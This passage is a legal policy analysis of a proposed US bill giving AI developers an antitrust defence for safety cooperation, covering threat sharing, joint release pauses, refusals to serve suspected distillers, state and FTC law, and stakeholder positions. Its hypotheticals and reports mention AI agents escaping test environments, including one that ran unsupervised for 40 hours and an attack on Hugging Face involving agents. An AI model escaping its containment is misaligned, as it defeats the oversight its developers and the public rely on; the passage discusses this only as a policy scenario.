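This reading fits the words fairly well, since the bill "shall not be construed to create any immunity or exemption from injunctive relief" in such a case. It also gives the clause about increased risk a purpose. The literal reading would make that clause useless, because it can matter only when the developers have proved their defence. Developers might argue that Congress removed an exemption from injunctions but left the conduct lawful, though a court that reads antitrust exemptions narrowly would probably disagree.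 Congress could remove the doubt by letting the Attorney General stop conduct that "would violate the antitrust laws but for section 3".

Even on this reading, the department must prove both an antitrust violation and the increase in risk. Section 4 gives it no general power to stop dangerous cooperation. If the three developers shared details of a jailbreak so carelessly that criminals obtained them, the exchange might increase the risk without harming competition, and the department would then have no antitrust case.

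The same pause could also be unlawful in the department's suit and lawful in the subscribers' suit, because section 4(b) applies only when the Attorney General seeks an injunction. If the department won a final judgment in a contested case, the Clayton Act would let the subscribers use it as prima facie evidence of a violation. But the developers could still raise their defence, and the subscribers could recover damages only by defeating it on one of its conditions, such as the purpose or notice requirement.

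An injunction might also change less than the department hoped. A judge can order the developers to abandon their agreement and stop discussing release dates, but each could then decide alone to withhold its model. The order would have the most effect if a developer wanted to release its model and only the agreement prevented it.

### From an official's decision to a judge's

The June version of the bill, Representative Latta's amendment in the U.S. House, let either the Attorney General or the FTC end the exemption by determining that the firms lacked good faith or were acting unreasonably against competition. Either could then seek an injunction.

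The amendment set no standard of proof for this determination and no procedure for contesting it. Suppose the FTC had decided that the thirty-day hold was unreasonable because ten days would have been enough. The developers might have asked a court to overturn that decision as arbitrary, but attacking the agency's reasoning is harder than defending their own conduct before a neutral judge. Under the July bill, the department must sue and persuade the judge that the hold would increase the danger. The developers must prove their good faith and purpose under either version.

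A determination under the June amendment could also have affected lawsuits brought by others. It removed any exemption "from the antitrust laws", apparently including the one the developers would raise if their subscribers sued them. An official could thus have exposed the developers to treble damages without going to court. Under the July bill, the developers lose protection only in the Attorney General's own injunction suit.

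The July version is fairer to firms, which could not sensibly rely on a protection that one official might withdraw. But it also removed a safeguard for customers. Under the June text, an enforcer could object that a sincere pause harmed competition far more than necessary. No public official can defeat the defence on that ground under the July text, because the department's extra argument concerns only AI risks.

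If Congress passes the measure as part of the annual defence bill, it could still return to the earlier approach, which let officials end the exemption by their own determination. Both known amendments for that bill would let them do so.

### What the notice does

Under the Schiff–Banks bill, the three developers could begin the hold on the same day they send their notice, without waiting for a reply. By comparison, companies planning a large merger must usually notify the government and wait thirty days before completing it.

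Without a waiting period, a thirty-day hold might end before the department had read the relevant documents. The department could ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge can issue before trial. In *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006), the Supreme Court held that each party has the same burden of proof at that stage as at trial. The developers would therefore have to show, perhaps within a few days, that they were likely to prove their defence. They would be wise to collect their evidence of danger and purpose before sending the notice.

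The notice must go to the Assistant Attorney General who heads the antitrust division. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reports that Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took over direct oversight of the division in mid-2026 without a formal announcement or consultation with the Senate. Developers could address the notice to the office rather than to a named person to avoid a dispute over who should receive it. The episode shows how few people might control enforcement of section 4. The June amendment would have let the FTC act if the department chose not to.

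Firms that want the department's opinion would have to ask for it separately. Woodward said in September that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Developers could still request a business review letter under the bill, although waiting for one might defeat the purpose of an urgent pause.

The department may use a notice only for section 4, so prosecutors apparently could not use it to prove a crime. The department also could not give it to the FTC or a state attorney general for a separate antitrust case, though federal law otherwise requires the department to share its investigative files with states that ask for them.

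That restriction could cause trouble when a notice describes a real emergency. If the developers report that a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, the department could probably ask government biologists whether the pause would increase the risk, which it needs to know for section 4. But it apparently could not forward the notice to health officials to help them prepare for an outbreak. The developers could warn those officials themselves, but Congress would do better to let the department pass on urgent safety information.

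The department must also keep notices from the public, so outsiders might not learn how many pauses were in force or how long they would last. Members of Congress could ask for the notices, since the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions do not apply to Congress, but the bill does not require the department to report to them. An annual count, without technical details, would show how often developers were using the protection.

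### Does the defence apply in a criminal case?

Firms can use the defence in "any action or proceeding brought under the antitrust laws", which includes criminal prosecutions under the Sherman Act. Executives could probably use it too, because the 2015 cyber-sharing act defines a private entity to include officers and employees.

The government must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, but Congress may require the defendant to prove a separate defence. In *Dixon v. United States* (2006), a woman charged with buying guns illegally said her boyfriend had threatened to kill her if she refused. The Supreme Court held that she had to prove this duress by a preponderance of the evidence.

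Congress cannot make defendants disprove part of the crime. Criminal antitrust liability requires intent, but an executive would probably fail if they argued that a safety purpose shows the absence of intent and that prosecutors must therefore disprove the purpose. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a defendant can have the necessary intent if it knows that its conduct will probably restrain competition. A developer that wants a pause only for safety can still know that the pause will keep products off the market.

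Defendants would have to prove their purpose, so if a jury were sure that two executives had agreed to an unlawful pause but found the evidence of their purpose evenly balanced, it would have to convict them. Each could face up to ten years in prison. Congress could prevent this, without affecting civil plaintiffs, by requiring prosecutors to disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt once a defendant had produced some evidence for it.

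Such a prosecution seems unlikely if the developers have described the pause to the department in advance. The department usually reserves criminal charges for clear violations such as price-fixing and bid-rigging. Developers that hide a pause run a greater risk, and they cannot use the bill's protection for delay without a notice.

### What the FTC keeps

The FTC's ban on unfair methods of competition covers Sherman Act violations and some conduct that the Sherman Act does not cover. The 2015 act counts this part of the FTC's statute among the antitrust laws, so the bill's defence would apply to that ban.

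In the FTC's own proceedings, developers would have to prove the defence to a less neutral decision-maker than a court. The commissioners vote to issue a complaint, an administrative judge hears the evidence, and the commissioners then decide the case. The developers could appeal to a federal court, but it would have to accept the commission's factual findings if substantial evidence supported them, and good faith and purpose are largely factual questions.

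FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has said that when AI companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, "all of my alarm bells go off", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving his personal opinion of the companies' lobbying and had not judged any particular agreement. Even so, developers would probably rather prove their motives to a federal judge than to the commission.

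Under the July bill, the FTC, unlike the Justice Department, would not receive notices and could not defeat a proven defence by showing that a pause increased AI risks. It could still challenge any cooperation that failed the bill's conditions. If it won, it could order the firms to stop, but it could not collect treble damages.

The FTC can also challenge an invitation to collude that nobody accepts, whereas section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. In 2010 it accused the truck-rental company U-Haul of inviting a competitor to raise prices, partly through its chief executive's remarks on a public call with investors, and U-Haul settled. An AI executive who publicly urged competitors to delay their models could face a similar accusation. The bill might not protect the executive, because it covers cooperation between two or more entities. The executive would have a stronger argument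 than U-Haul had if the statement also asked the government to act, since firms may lobby for restrictions that they could not lawfully agree on among themselves.

The FTC's current investigation of AI companies does not appear to concern competition. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) contrasts it with a 2024 inquiry into AI developers' partnerships with cloud companies, which did examine competition. In October the FTC confirmed that its subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI concerned possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. The bill would not interrupt such an investigation, because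 its defence applies only to antitrust claims.

### How far the bill reaches state law

A federal exemption would protect developers much less if states could punish the same conduct under their own antitrust laws. The bill largely prevents this by borrowing the 2015 act's definition of "antitrust laws", which includes state antitrust laws to the extent that they are consistent with the federal ones.

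The bill defines state laws as consistent with federal law "to the extent they do not conflict". Many states give plaintiffs more rights than federal law does, such as damages for indirect purchasers. Without this definition, a state might have argued that such a law was inconsistent with federal law and therefore outside the exemption. In *California v. ARC America* (1989), the Supreme Court held that federal antitrust law does not displace state laws that give indirect purchasers damages. The exemption should therefore reach those laws, because they go further than federal law without conflicting with it.

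For example, lawyers might subscribe to a legal research service built on a delayed AI model. If the developers prove their defence, the lawyers lose their state-law claim for damages and any federal claim for an injunction. Otherwise, they keep both.

A state could also argue that a law punishing a pause Congress permits conflicts with federal law, and so falls outside the exemption. This would probably fail too. The definition compares state laws with the older federal antitrust statutes, not with the new exemption. And if a state law does conflict with an act of Congress, the federal law prevails under the Constitution.

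State attorneys general would keep the power to sue when the Justice Department does nothing. In 1988 the FTC conditionally approved a merger between two supermarket companies, American Stores and Lucky Stores. California sued the next day, and the Supreme Court later confirmed that a judge could order the merged company to break up. A state could likewise challenge an AI pause that the department had decided to leave alone. But it could not use section 4(b), so it could defeat the defence only if the pause failed the condition on purpose or one of the defence's other conditions.

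Suits by several states would be especially hard on developers, who must prove the defence in each one. A developer with an 80 per cent chance of success in each of five independent suits has only about a 33 per cent chance of winning all five. The actual chance would probably be higher, because the suits would share much of the same evidence. But a court may stop a developer from rearguing a point it lost to another plaintiff, while a state that took no part in an earlier case can contest a point the developer won. Since 2022, states have also been able to keep their federal antitrust suits out of the procedure that groups similar cases before one judge.

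A state could also sue under a law that may not count as "state antitrust law". California's Unfair Competition Law forbids "unfair" business practices, and the state's highest court has held that these can include conduct that violates the policy or spirit of the antitrust laws. A prosecutor might use it against a pause that the bill exempts. The developers could reply that this was an antitrust claim under another name, and they would have a good chance of persuading a judge.

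The exemption would not protect the three developers from an ordinary consumer protection claim. In October a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for alleged violations of consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. If the developers told subscribers that their models were late for technical reasons, when the real cause was a joint hold, a state could sue over the false explanation even if the hold met every condition of the exemption.

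## What would each design mean for the cooperation AI firms want?

AI firms can probably exchange technical warnings lawfully whichever design Congress chooses. The choice matters much more if they agree to hold back their models or to refuse to serve a competitor. Five hypothetical cases show how the results differ under present law, the Schiff–Banks bill, a broad immunity and a system of government approval.

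Koenig reports that AI companies have asked for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Under the broad immunity considered here, Congress would go further and bar every antitrust suit over cooperation on serious AI dangers, whatever the firms' motives. The government approval system considered here would work like section 708 of the Defense Production Act, with advance approval and a defence for firms that keep to the approved terms, except that AI firms could propose an agreement themselves.

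No court has decided a case like any of these five, so the results in the table are predictions.

| Case | Likely plaintiff and claim | Present law | Schiff–Banks defence | Broad immunity | Government approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms exchange account patterns that suggest distillation | A customer they blocked by mistake; unlawful exchange and boycott | Firms probably win if each decides alone whom to block | Firms probably win if they prove their purpose and controls | Judge dismisses the suit | Firms win if they kept to the terms |
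| Three firms share a report on an agent that escaped its test environment | The maker of the software that failed to contain it; boycott | Firms very probably win unless they agreed to drop the software | Covers the report but not an agreement to drop the software | Judge dismisses the suit | Firms win, but approval comes too late without a standing agreement |
| Three firms run joint biological-weapons tests and see each other's unreleased results | Subscribers; exchange of competitive information | Firms probably win if the results do not affect commercial decisions | Firms probably win if their controls worked | Judge dismisses the suit | Firms win if they kept to the terms |
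| Four firms agree not to release models above a capability level for six months | Subscribers; output restriction | Firms could easily lose, perhaps under the per se rule | Uncertain; depends on notice and motive | Judge dismisses the suit, even if the motive was commercial | Firms win if they kept to the terms |
| Three firms jointly refuse to serve a suspected distiller that is also a rival | The rival; boycott | Firms could easily lose | Firms probably lose | Judge dismisses the suit, even if the rival did nothing wrong | Firms win if they followed an approved procedure |

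### Warnings and joint tests

In the first case, two developers compare network addresses, behavioural patterns and hashed prompts from suspicious accounts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) describes a similar real exchange that the three companies run through the Frontier Model Forum. Suppose the comparison also flags a tutoring company that uses both developers' models to write thousands of practice questions. Both developers block the company, and it sues.

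Under present law the tutoring company would probably lose. It would have to show harm to competition as well as to itself, and it has no evidence of an agreement if each developer reviewed the account and made its own decision. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the developers could keep their defence despite the mistake, because the bill's list of security purposes includes "identifying" and "investigating" a risk, and investigators sometimes suspect the wrong person. But the developers would have to prove that they were looking for a risk the bill covers, such as copying by a lab that the Chinese state directs.

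The tutoring company might do better to sue for breach of contract or misuse of its data. Neither the Schiff–Banks bill nor an immunity limited to antitrust law would affect those claims.

In the second case, an AI agent escapes from a test through a flaw in containment software that the developer bought from another company. The developer sends a report to two competitors, and within a week all three have stopped using the software. The software's maker sues. Three customers can each drop a product after learning of the same flaw without any agreement, so the maker would need evidence of an agreement, such as a message asking the others to cancel their contracts. Given that evidence, the bill would protect the warning but probably not the joint cancellation, because its protection for exchanges excludes boycotts.

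Approving each escape report individually would be far too slow for the government. Just Security notes that the agencies' existing review procedures often take months. The government could instead approve a standing agreement listing the kinds of report developers may exchange, and developers could then send each report immediately.

In the third case, three developers test their unreleased models for dangerous biological knowledge and see each other's results. Unlike the developers in the earlier example, they do not promise to hold anything back. Subscribers claim that the leading developer slowed down once it learned how far behind its competitors were.

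Agency guidance could make such tests easier to defend. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, has asked the agencies to presume that genuine joint research ventures in AI promote competition if they are reasonably limited to activities such as research, testing and validation. The developers could also limit their liability to actual damages by notifying the agencies under the NCRPA. Just Security argues that this route is generally unavailable in AI because formal contracts often do not suit the work. That objection is fair for an urgent warning, but a joint biological evaluation takes weeks to plan, which is ample time to sign a contract.

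Under the Schiff–Banks bill, the third case would depend mainly on how the developers used the results. Suppose the leader's chief executive postpones a launch a few days after reading them. The leader used the results for security if it delayed to check its own model after learning that a competitor's had given dangerous advice about a virus, but probably used them commercially if it delayed because they showed that nobody else would be ready before summer. The developers could reduce the risk of commercial use by having an outside laboratory tell each of them only which dangers the tests found, without the scores.

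### A six-month limit on releases

Suppose four developers agree that for six months none of them will release a model that scores above 70 on a shared test of hacking ability. The first has a finished model that scores 76. The second expects to have one that scores 71 in two months. The other two have models that score 55 and 50. Subscribers sue all four.

Under present law, the subscribers would call this a plain output restriction, and the developers would struggle to identify a joint project that needs it. If the judge applied the per se rule, a good cause would be no defence. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court was willing to assume that the old fees had been unreasonably low, but it still condemned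 the boycott under the per se rule. The AI developers differ in that they are giving up income, whereas the lawyers wanted a pay rise, but both groups are competitors that agreed to withhold supply.

Felstead points out that, to work, a pause needs commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, and that those same features prove an agreement between competitors. Under present law, a firm's lawyers might therefore advise it to keep the arrangement vague, which would make it less effective. The Schiff–Banks bill removes most of that reason for vagueness because it already requires the developers to describe the restriction to the Justice Department, so an inspection clause gives the subscribers little extra proof of an agreement.

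The bill's defence would depend on the developers' motive, and the way they chose the limit could be the best evidence of that motive. Suppose their safety staff first proposed 80, the score at which they thought an untrained person could attack a power station, and the developers lowered it to 70 only after the other three learned that the first developer's model had scored 76. A judge could reasonably infer that the three wanted to stop that model for commercial reasons, rather than prevent the attack. If outside experts had chosen 70 before anyone knew the scores, the developers would have a much stronger defence.

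The judge would also ask whether the restriction matches the danger. A ban on release makes sense if the developers fear that criminals will use the models, but it does much less to stop a model from escaping during development. In the attack on Hugging Face, about 95 per cent of the agents were running an internal OpenAI research model, according to Holland & Knight. If the developers cited loss of control as the risk in their notice but could keep using the models internally, the subscribers could argue that the stated purpose was a pretext.

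A flat six-month limit is also harder to justify than one a developer can escape by making its model safer. Holland & Knight describes the capability checkpoints that might follow from Amodei's proposal. A model that can break into computer systems at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety checks before release. Developers would still compete to pass the checks first. Under the rule of reason, that competition would reduce the harm the subscribers could prove. Under the bill, it would be evidence that the developers wanted safer models rather than a six-month break from competition.

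The pause might also last longer than closed models' lead over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Just Security cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities in mid-2026. By the end of a six-month pause, criminals might have an open model as capable as the ones the developers had held back. That would help the Attorney General argue, in a suit for an injunction, that the pause increased AI risks overall.

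The developers could answer that the delay also slows foreign labs that rely on distillation. How strong that answer is depends on how much of those labs' progress comes from distillation, which outsiders cannot easily measure. A clause ending the pause as soon as anyone released a comparable model would help the developers either way, because they would have trouble explaining what danger any further delay was preventing.

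A broad immunity would end the subscribers' suit without any inquiry into the limit, even if the developers had chosen it to hold back the first developer's model. Under government approval, the Attorney General could ask, before customers lost anything, why the limit was 70 and why six months was necessary. But the first developer's model is already finished and might be on sale before the Attorney General decides. Approval would work better for a pause that the developers design in advance and start only when a model fails a test.

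None of these American laws would bind the European Commission. If the four developers held their models back in Europe too, they would need a separate justification under European competition law.

### Refusing to serve a rival

In the last case, three developers suspect that an American start-up trained its cheap coding model on their models' answers. They compare evidence, agree to cut the start-up off, and close its accounts on the same day. The start-up sues them, alleging a boycott.

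The closest precedent is *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). The Guild's members designed women's clothes that other manufacturers copied and sold for less, so the members agreed not to sell to shops that stocked the copies. The Supreme Court held that the FTC could forbid the boycott. It added that the result would be the same even if the copying were a legal wrong in every state, because competitors may not combine to enforce the law themselves.

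The AI developers could distinguish the case. The guild's boycott affected shops as well as the copiers, while the developers cut off only the firm they suspect of copying them. Each developer is also entitled to enforce its own terms of service alone. But the guild's argument was very close to theirs, so the precedent would make it hard to defend an agreement by all three to refuse service.

The start-up would have little evidence of a joint refusal if the second developer had investigated independently and blocked it a week after the first did, and the third had kept it as a customer. The harm to its business would also matter, and would be smaller if it could buy similar access from a fourth developer and larger if its customers expected it to offer all three models through one service.

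The Schiff–Banks bill would probably not shield a joint refusal. Even if the developers avoided the boycott exclusion by notifying the Justice Department of a limit on the "use" of their models, they would still have to connect an American start-up to one of the bill's six risks and prove that they did not act to protect their sales.

The developers' treatment of other suspects could be decisive. Suppose they found 40 American companies that seemed to be distilling their models, including four that sold competing products. If they cut off only those four, a court would probably conclude that they wanted to remove competitors. They could argue much more convincingly that their purpose was security if they cut off all 40 and offered each a way to contest the decision. Their argument would be stronger still if the start-up had removed the safeguards against weapons questions and planned to let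 anyone download the result.

Foreign ownership would also help, but would not remove the commercial motive. Just Security reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Kimi K3 could take customers from Anthropic as well as worry national security officials.

The broad immunity is hardest to justify in this case because one company could lose its whole business over a false accusation, whereas a pause harms each subscriber only a little. The immunity would defeat the company's antitrust claim even if the developers knew the accusation was false. The company might still sue for defamation or breach of contract, but it could not get treble damages, and the contract claim could fail because many service contracts let the provider close an account for almost any reason.

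Government approval could protect a fair procedure instead of a particular decision. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to two small securities firms in Texas, and it would not tell the firms why. The Supreme Court held that the exchange had violated the Sherman Act because it gave the firms no notice and no chance to answer. AI developers do not have the exchange's legal duty to regulate its members, so they could not rely on a fair hearing alone under present law. But an approved agreement could require evidence of distillation, a warning to the accused company and an appeal to someone independent. A start-up that received none of these could then sue.

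### Precautions that a defence rewards

A firm that expects to prove its purpose in court has reason to prepare while it is cooperating. It would help to state the purpose in writing, keep exchanges strictly technical, separate safety staff from commercial staff, control how shared information is used, and make release decisions independently. Mondaq recommends several similar steps under present law and says firms should also consider whom the arrangement excludes. A threat exchange that admits any developer able to keep its information secure is less likely to be sued by a developer left out.

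Before the developers exchange anything, each should write down the purpose of cooperating, including the danger, the evidence for it and why cooperation would help. The purpose should be specific enough for somebody to check later, such as "find out whether the flaw that let our agent escape also exists in other developers' test environments". "Promote responsible AI" would be too vague because it could describe almost anything.

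But the rules of evidence make such records more useful to plaintiffs than to the firms that wrote them. A plaintiff can normally use a firm's own documents against it. If the firm offers the same document to prove its motive, the plaintiff can object that it is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. An exception covers statements of a person's intentions at the time, so a memo that safety staff wrote when they made the decision has a good chance of reaching the jury. A memo that looks as if lawyers prepared it for trial has less chance. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway offered an account of a collision by its driver, who had died before the trial. The Supreme Court refused to treat the account as an ordinary business record because its main use was in litigation, not in running a railway.

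An honest record may also mention money, because directors deciding whether to delay a model should ask what the delay will cost their company and its competitors. The answer can look like a commercial motive. It is safer for the board to record both the safety reason and the commercial effect, and to explain why it would have made the same decision without the commercial effect.

Firms cannot avoid the problem by keeping no records. In *Epic Games v. Google*, a 2023 antitrust trial, the judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chat messages. He told the jurors they could infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google's case, and they found against the company. A firm that has to prove a defence has even more to lose, because it also needs the records as evidence.

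**Technical content only.** Developers can easily leave commercial details out of a warning about a jailbreak, but this is harder when the danger is what a model can do. If a developer reports that an agent worked unsupervised for 40 hours before it escaped, other safety teams learn what to prepare for, but competitors also learn how good the agent is. Saying only that the agent worked for "more than a day" would reveal less, but a recipient that stopped its own tests after 30 hours would not learn that it should run them longer.

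**Separate staff.** Companies planning a merger often let only a "clean team", with no role in pricing or sales, see each other's sensitive data. AI developers could do the same with joint test results. However, a safety team must be able to influence product decisions, including by stopping a launch if a competitor's test shows that its own company's model may be dangerous. The team could tell the launch committee that the model needs another biological test without revealing whose results prompted the advice. But the engineers who repair the model may need the details, and they are often also building the next product.

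The developers can log who opens shared files and set a date after which nobody may use them. The log can prove that no salesperson ever saw a competitor's results. But if it shows that the head of sales opened the file two days before the company raised its prices, the subscribers' lawyers will use that as central evidence. A firm that expects a lawsuit cannot delete the files when it has finished with them, but it could move them to a locked archive that only its outside lawyers can open. This would prevent further use and preserve the evidence.

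**Independent release decisions.** After a joint test, each developer should decide for itself whether and when to release its model, and should not tell the others before it tells the public. This is probably the most valuable of the five precautions, because it makes an agreement on output harder for a plaintiff to prove. In the last of the five cases, it would mean that each developer decided separately whether to keep the start-up as a customer.

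A drawback of this precaution is that it rules out a joint pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop certain training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead notes that no lab paused and attributes this to each lab's doubt that the others would follow. To remove that doubt, developers have to make promises to each other, and they then need a defence or some other protection for the agreement.

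All five precautions take time, which matters most when a warning is urgent. Just Security reports that a lengthy legal review can deter busy researchers from even asking to collaborate, and that small start-ups have fewer lawyers to spare. If an attack compromises 500 accounts a day and lawyers take three days to approve a warning, the attack will compromise another 1,500 accounts before the other developers hear of it.

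The Schiff–Banks bill would shorten this review because lawyers would no longer need to predict how a judge would weigh the effects on competition. They would still have to check the risk, the purpose and the recipient's controls. For routine warnings, they could do most of this once by approving a form with fields for the attack, the affected models and the suggested repair. A researcher could then send the form without waiting for a lawyer, who could read it later. A form would be much less useful for a joint pause, because lawyers would have to examine each developer's reasons for joining.

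## Who favours which design, and how strong are their arguments?

Few people in this debate object to AI firms warning each other about attacks. The disagreement is over whether the firms need a new law to do it, and whether any law should let them slow down together. Some scholars and policy advocates want Congress to protect cooperation firmly, while the sponsors of the Schiff–Banks bill want a defence with strict conditions. Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed in November 2026 prefer official guidance to a statute, and several current and former officials see no need for an exemption.

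### Firm protection by statute

Felstead concedes that most safety cooperation would probably survive a lawsuit, but he wants legislation because firms may not be willing to risk one. He writes that a company's chief lawyer has to ask whether the company wants years of litigation, with treble damages, class actions and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy.

He would have Congress protect exchanges of information by adding AI risks to the 2015 cyber-sharing act or copying that act's exemption into a new law. To protect joint pauses, such as one triggered by the discovery of a dangerous new capability, he would amend the NCRPA, which now excludes restrictions on output. A pause would qualify if it were "demonstrably linked" to reducing a risk and the firms had agreed on it through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

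Felstead's conditions concern the pause itself, whereas protection under the Schiff–Banks bill depends mainly on the firms' motives. The bill keeps the firms' notices secret and sets no time limit, so a pause made in good faith could satisfy the bill without meeting Felstead's conditions.

The NCRPA tells courts to consider "all relevant factors affecting competition", so his amendment would have to add safety to those factors. If it merely brought pauses within the act, the firms would escape the per se rule, but a judge might still refuse to count a lower risk of catastrophe in their favour.

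The Just Security article argues that Congress should pass the Schiff–Banks bill, mainly because agency guidance cannot stop private suits or state claims. It points out that the agencies' 2014 statement on cyber threats left enough doubt for Congress to legislate 20 months later. It accepts that the 2015 act may not have changed much about what was lawful, but says the act was valuable because it made the law clear.

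They also describe a delay that the government itself might want. A recent executive order asks developers to voluntarily let officials review new frontier models for 30 days before release. Several developers might be willing to allow 90 days, but none wants to wait alone while its rivals launch. If they agreed to wait together, a plaintiff could call the agreement an output restriction.

The Law Reform Institute, the authors' organisation, drafted an exemption in 2025, and Felstead reproduces part of it. It protected exchanges made "for the purpose of" reducing a frontier-model risk, even if that was not their only purpose. But it also let the Justice Department and the FTC seek an injunction against any anticompetitive conduct that would have been illegal without the exemption. An agency could therefore have stopped an exchange that hurt customers, even if its purpose was sincere. The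 2026 bill has a stricter test for motive but gives customers less protection once a firm has proved a good motive.

### The sponsors' conditional defence

The bill's sponsors present its conditions as a reason to trust it. The one-page summary from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff has one column for what companies may do and another for "what stays illegal". The second column includes the companies' burden of proof, along with price-fixing and boycotts.

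The bill has unusually broad support. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff lists Google, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the America First Policy Institute among its endorsers, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) adds supportive statements from staff at two conservative think tanks, the Heritage Foundation and American Compass. American Compass's competition policy chair acknowledges that exchanges between rivals can put competition at risk, but thinks the exemption keeps that risk small.

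These supporters talk about sharing threat information and resisting foreign theft. None of those quoted by the two senators' offices mentions delaying a model, and Banks's summary of the key provisions also omits it. Some endorsers presumably want joint pauses, since the Future of Life Institute called for one in 2023. But the length of the list is much better evidence of support for section 3(a)(1), on information and assistance, than for section 3(a)(2), on delay.

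### Guidance without a statute

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel whether antitrust law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the rollout of AI as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. The most common answer was that firms need no exemption but would benefit from guidance.

The experts opposed a statutory exemption for several reasons. One feared that new technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, and noted that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily. Another predicted that a single exemption for every situation would be incoherent and recommended business review letters instead, but wished for more confidence in today's agencies. A third did not ask for guidance either. This expert admitted that leaving the law unchanged might deter useful cooperation, but thought a standards body could handle safety without another special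 exception.

The survey is only a rough guide to expert opinion. The Chamber chose the panel, published the answers anonymously and did not say how many people replied. The question was about slowing down, so we learn little about what the experts think of protecting threat reports. One of the two suggested answers combined an exemption with guidance, although many respondents wanted only the guidance.

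Stanley Woodward, who oversees the Justice Department's antitrust division, takes a similar view. According to Mondaq, he suggested that existing law can accommodate safety cooperation and pointed to the 2014 cyber statement. Guidance suits the agencies because it preserves their discretion, though a firm's lawyers may dislike it for that reason.

### No exemption

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, objects to AI companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Regulation can keep new companies out of a market, and an exemption can let the existing ones stop competing with each other. Together, they could remove the two main sources of pressure on the leading firms. The Indian Express quotes him as saying the companies want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge".

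Ferguson's objection is stronger against Anthropic's wider programme than against the Schiff–Banks bill, which imposes no new regulation and is open to small developers. He may also be more open to guidance than to an exemption. Felstead notes that Ferguson voted in 2024 against withdrawing the agencies' guidelines on competitor collaboration.

Two enforcers from the previous administration also oppose an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division, says legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work", as Mondaq reports. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argues that existing laws already deal with dangerous, unvetted or defective products. Her argument is stronger for a chatbot on sale than for an unreleased model that escapes during a test, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

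Supporters of a statute could reply to Kanter that exempting conduct that is already lawful would do little harm and would save firms the cost of proving their innocence. That is a fair reply for technical warnings, but it does not work for a joint pause, because the exemption would then permit conduct that current law may well prohibit.

Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, does not want a small group of companies with common commercial interests to write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, so he has an interest of his own. Cohere might gain from a pause it did not join, but it could lose if the leading developers agreed on safety standards that only they could afford.

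Press commentators of different political views share this suspicion. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), in the Washington Monthly, calls the companies' request "a ruse" but offers a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could cope with the rules Amodei wants. PYMNTS, citing The Hill, reports that lawmakers and smaller technology companies have also questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest firms.

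### Is antitrust law really what stops firms cooperating?

The best evidence that antitrust law deters cooperation is still Chris Meserole's testimony that members of the Frontier Model Forum had avoided discussing how to counter distillation. The Just Security article adds that employees of leading developers often blame their lawyers' antitrust concerns off the record. It also quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that cautious legal teams would block most contact between ordinary employees of rival firms. This evidence is weaker because outsiders cannot check the off-the-record remarks and the 2024 claim is a prediction.

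The same authors admit that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. OpenAI has said it was already holding safety talks with Anthropic and Google and needed no waiver for them. In his 2025 paper, Felstead saw no legal barrier to an AI firm asking the Justice Department for a business review, but apparently none had yet done so. He suggests firms feared an unclear answer. They may also have had no project they wanted badly enough to ask about.

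The 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models fits either explanation. Their lawyers may have objected to including unreleased models, or their executives may not have wanted a rival to see them. If a developer also refuses to show an unreleased model to an independent laboratory that doesn't compete with it, antitrust law is probably not the main reason it withholds the model from rivals.

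Even if legal fear is real, removing it might achieve little if executives would reject most safety projects for commercial reasons anyway. Suppose firms are considering 100 useful projects. Their lawyers would block 40 per cent and their executives, deciding independently of the lawyers, would block half, so 30 would go ahead. If Congress removed the lawyers' objections, 50 would. But if the executives would block 95 per cent, the same law would raise the number only from three to five.

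Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, offers a reason to pass it even if the firms exaggerate their fear of antitrust liability. With legal protection, he says, companies "lose the excuse for staying silent". If they still did not cooperate, outsiders would have better evidence that rivalry was the reason. But companies might still cite antitrust risk under a law that makes them prove an exclusive purpose.

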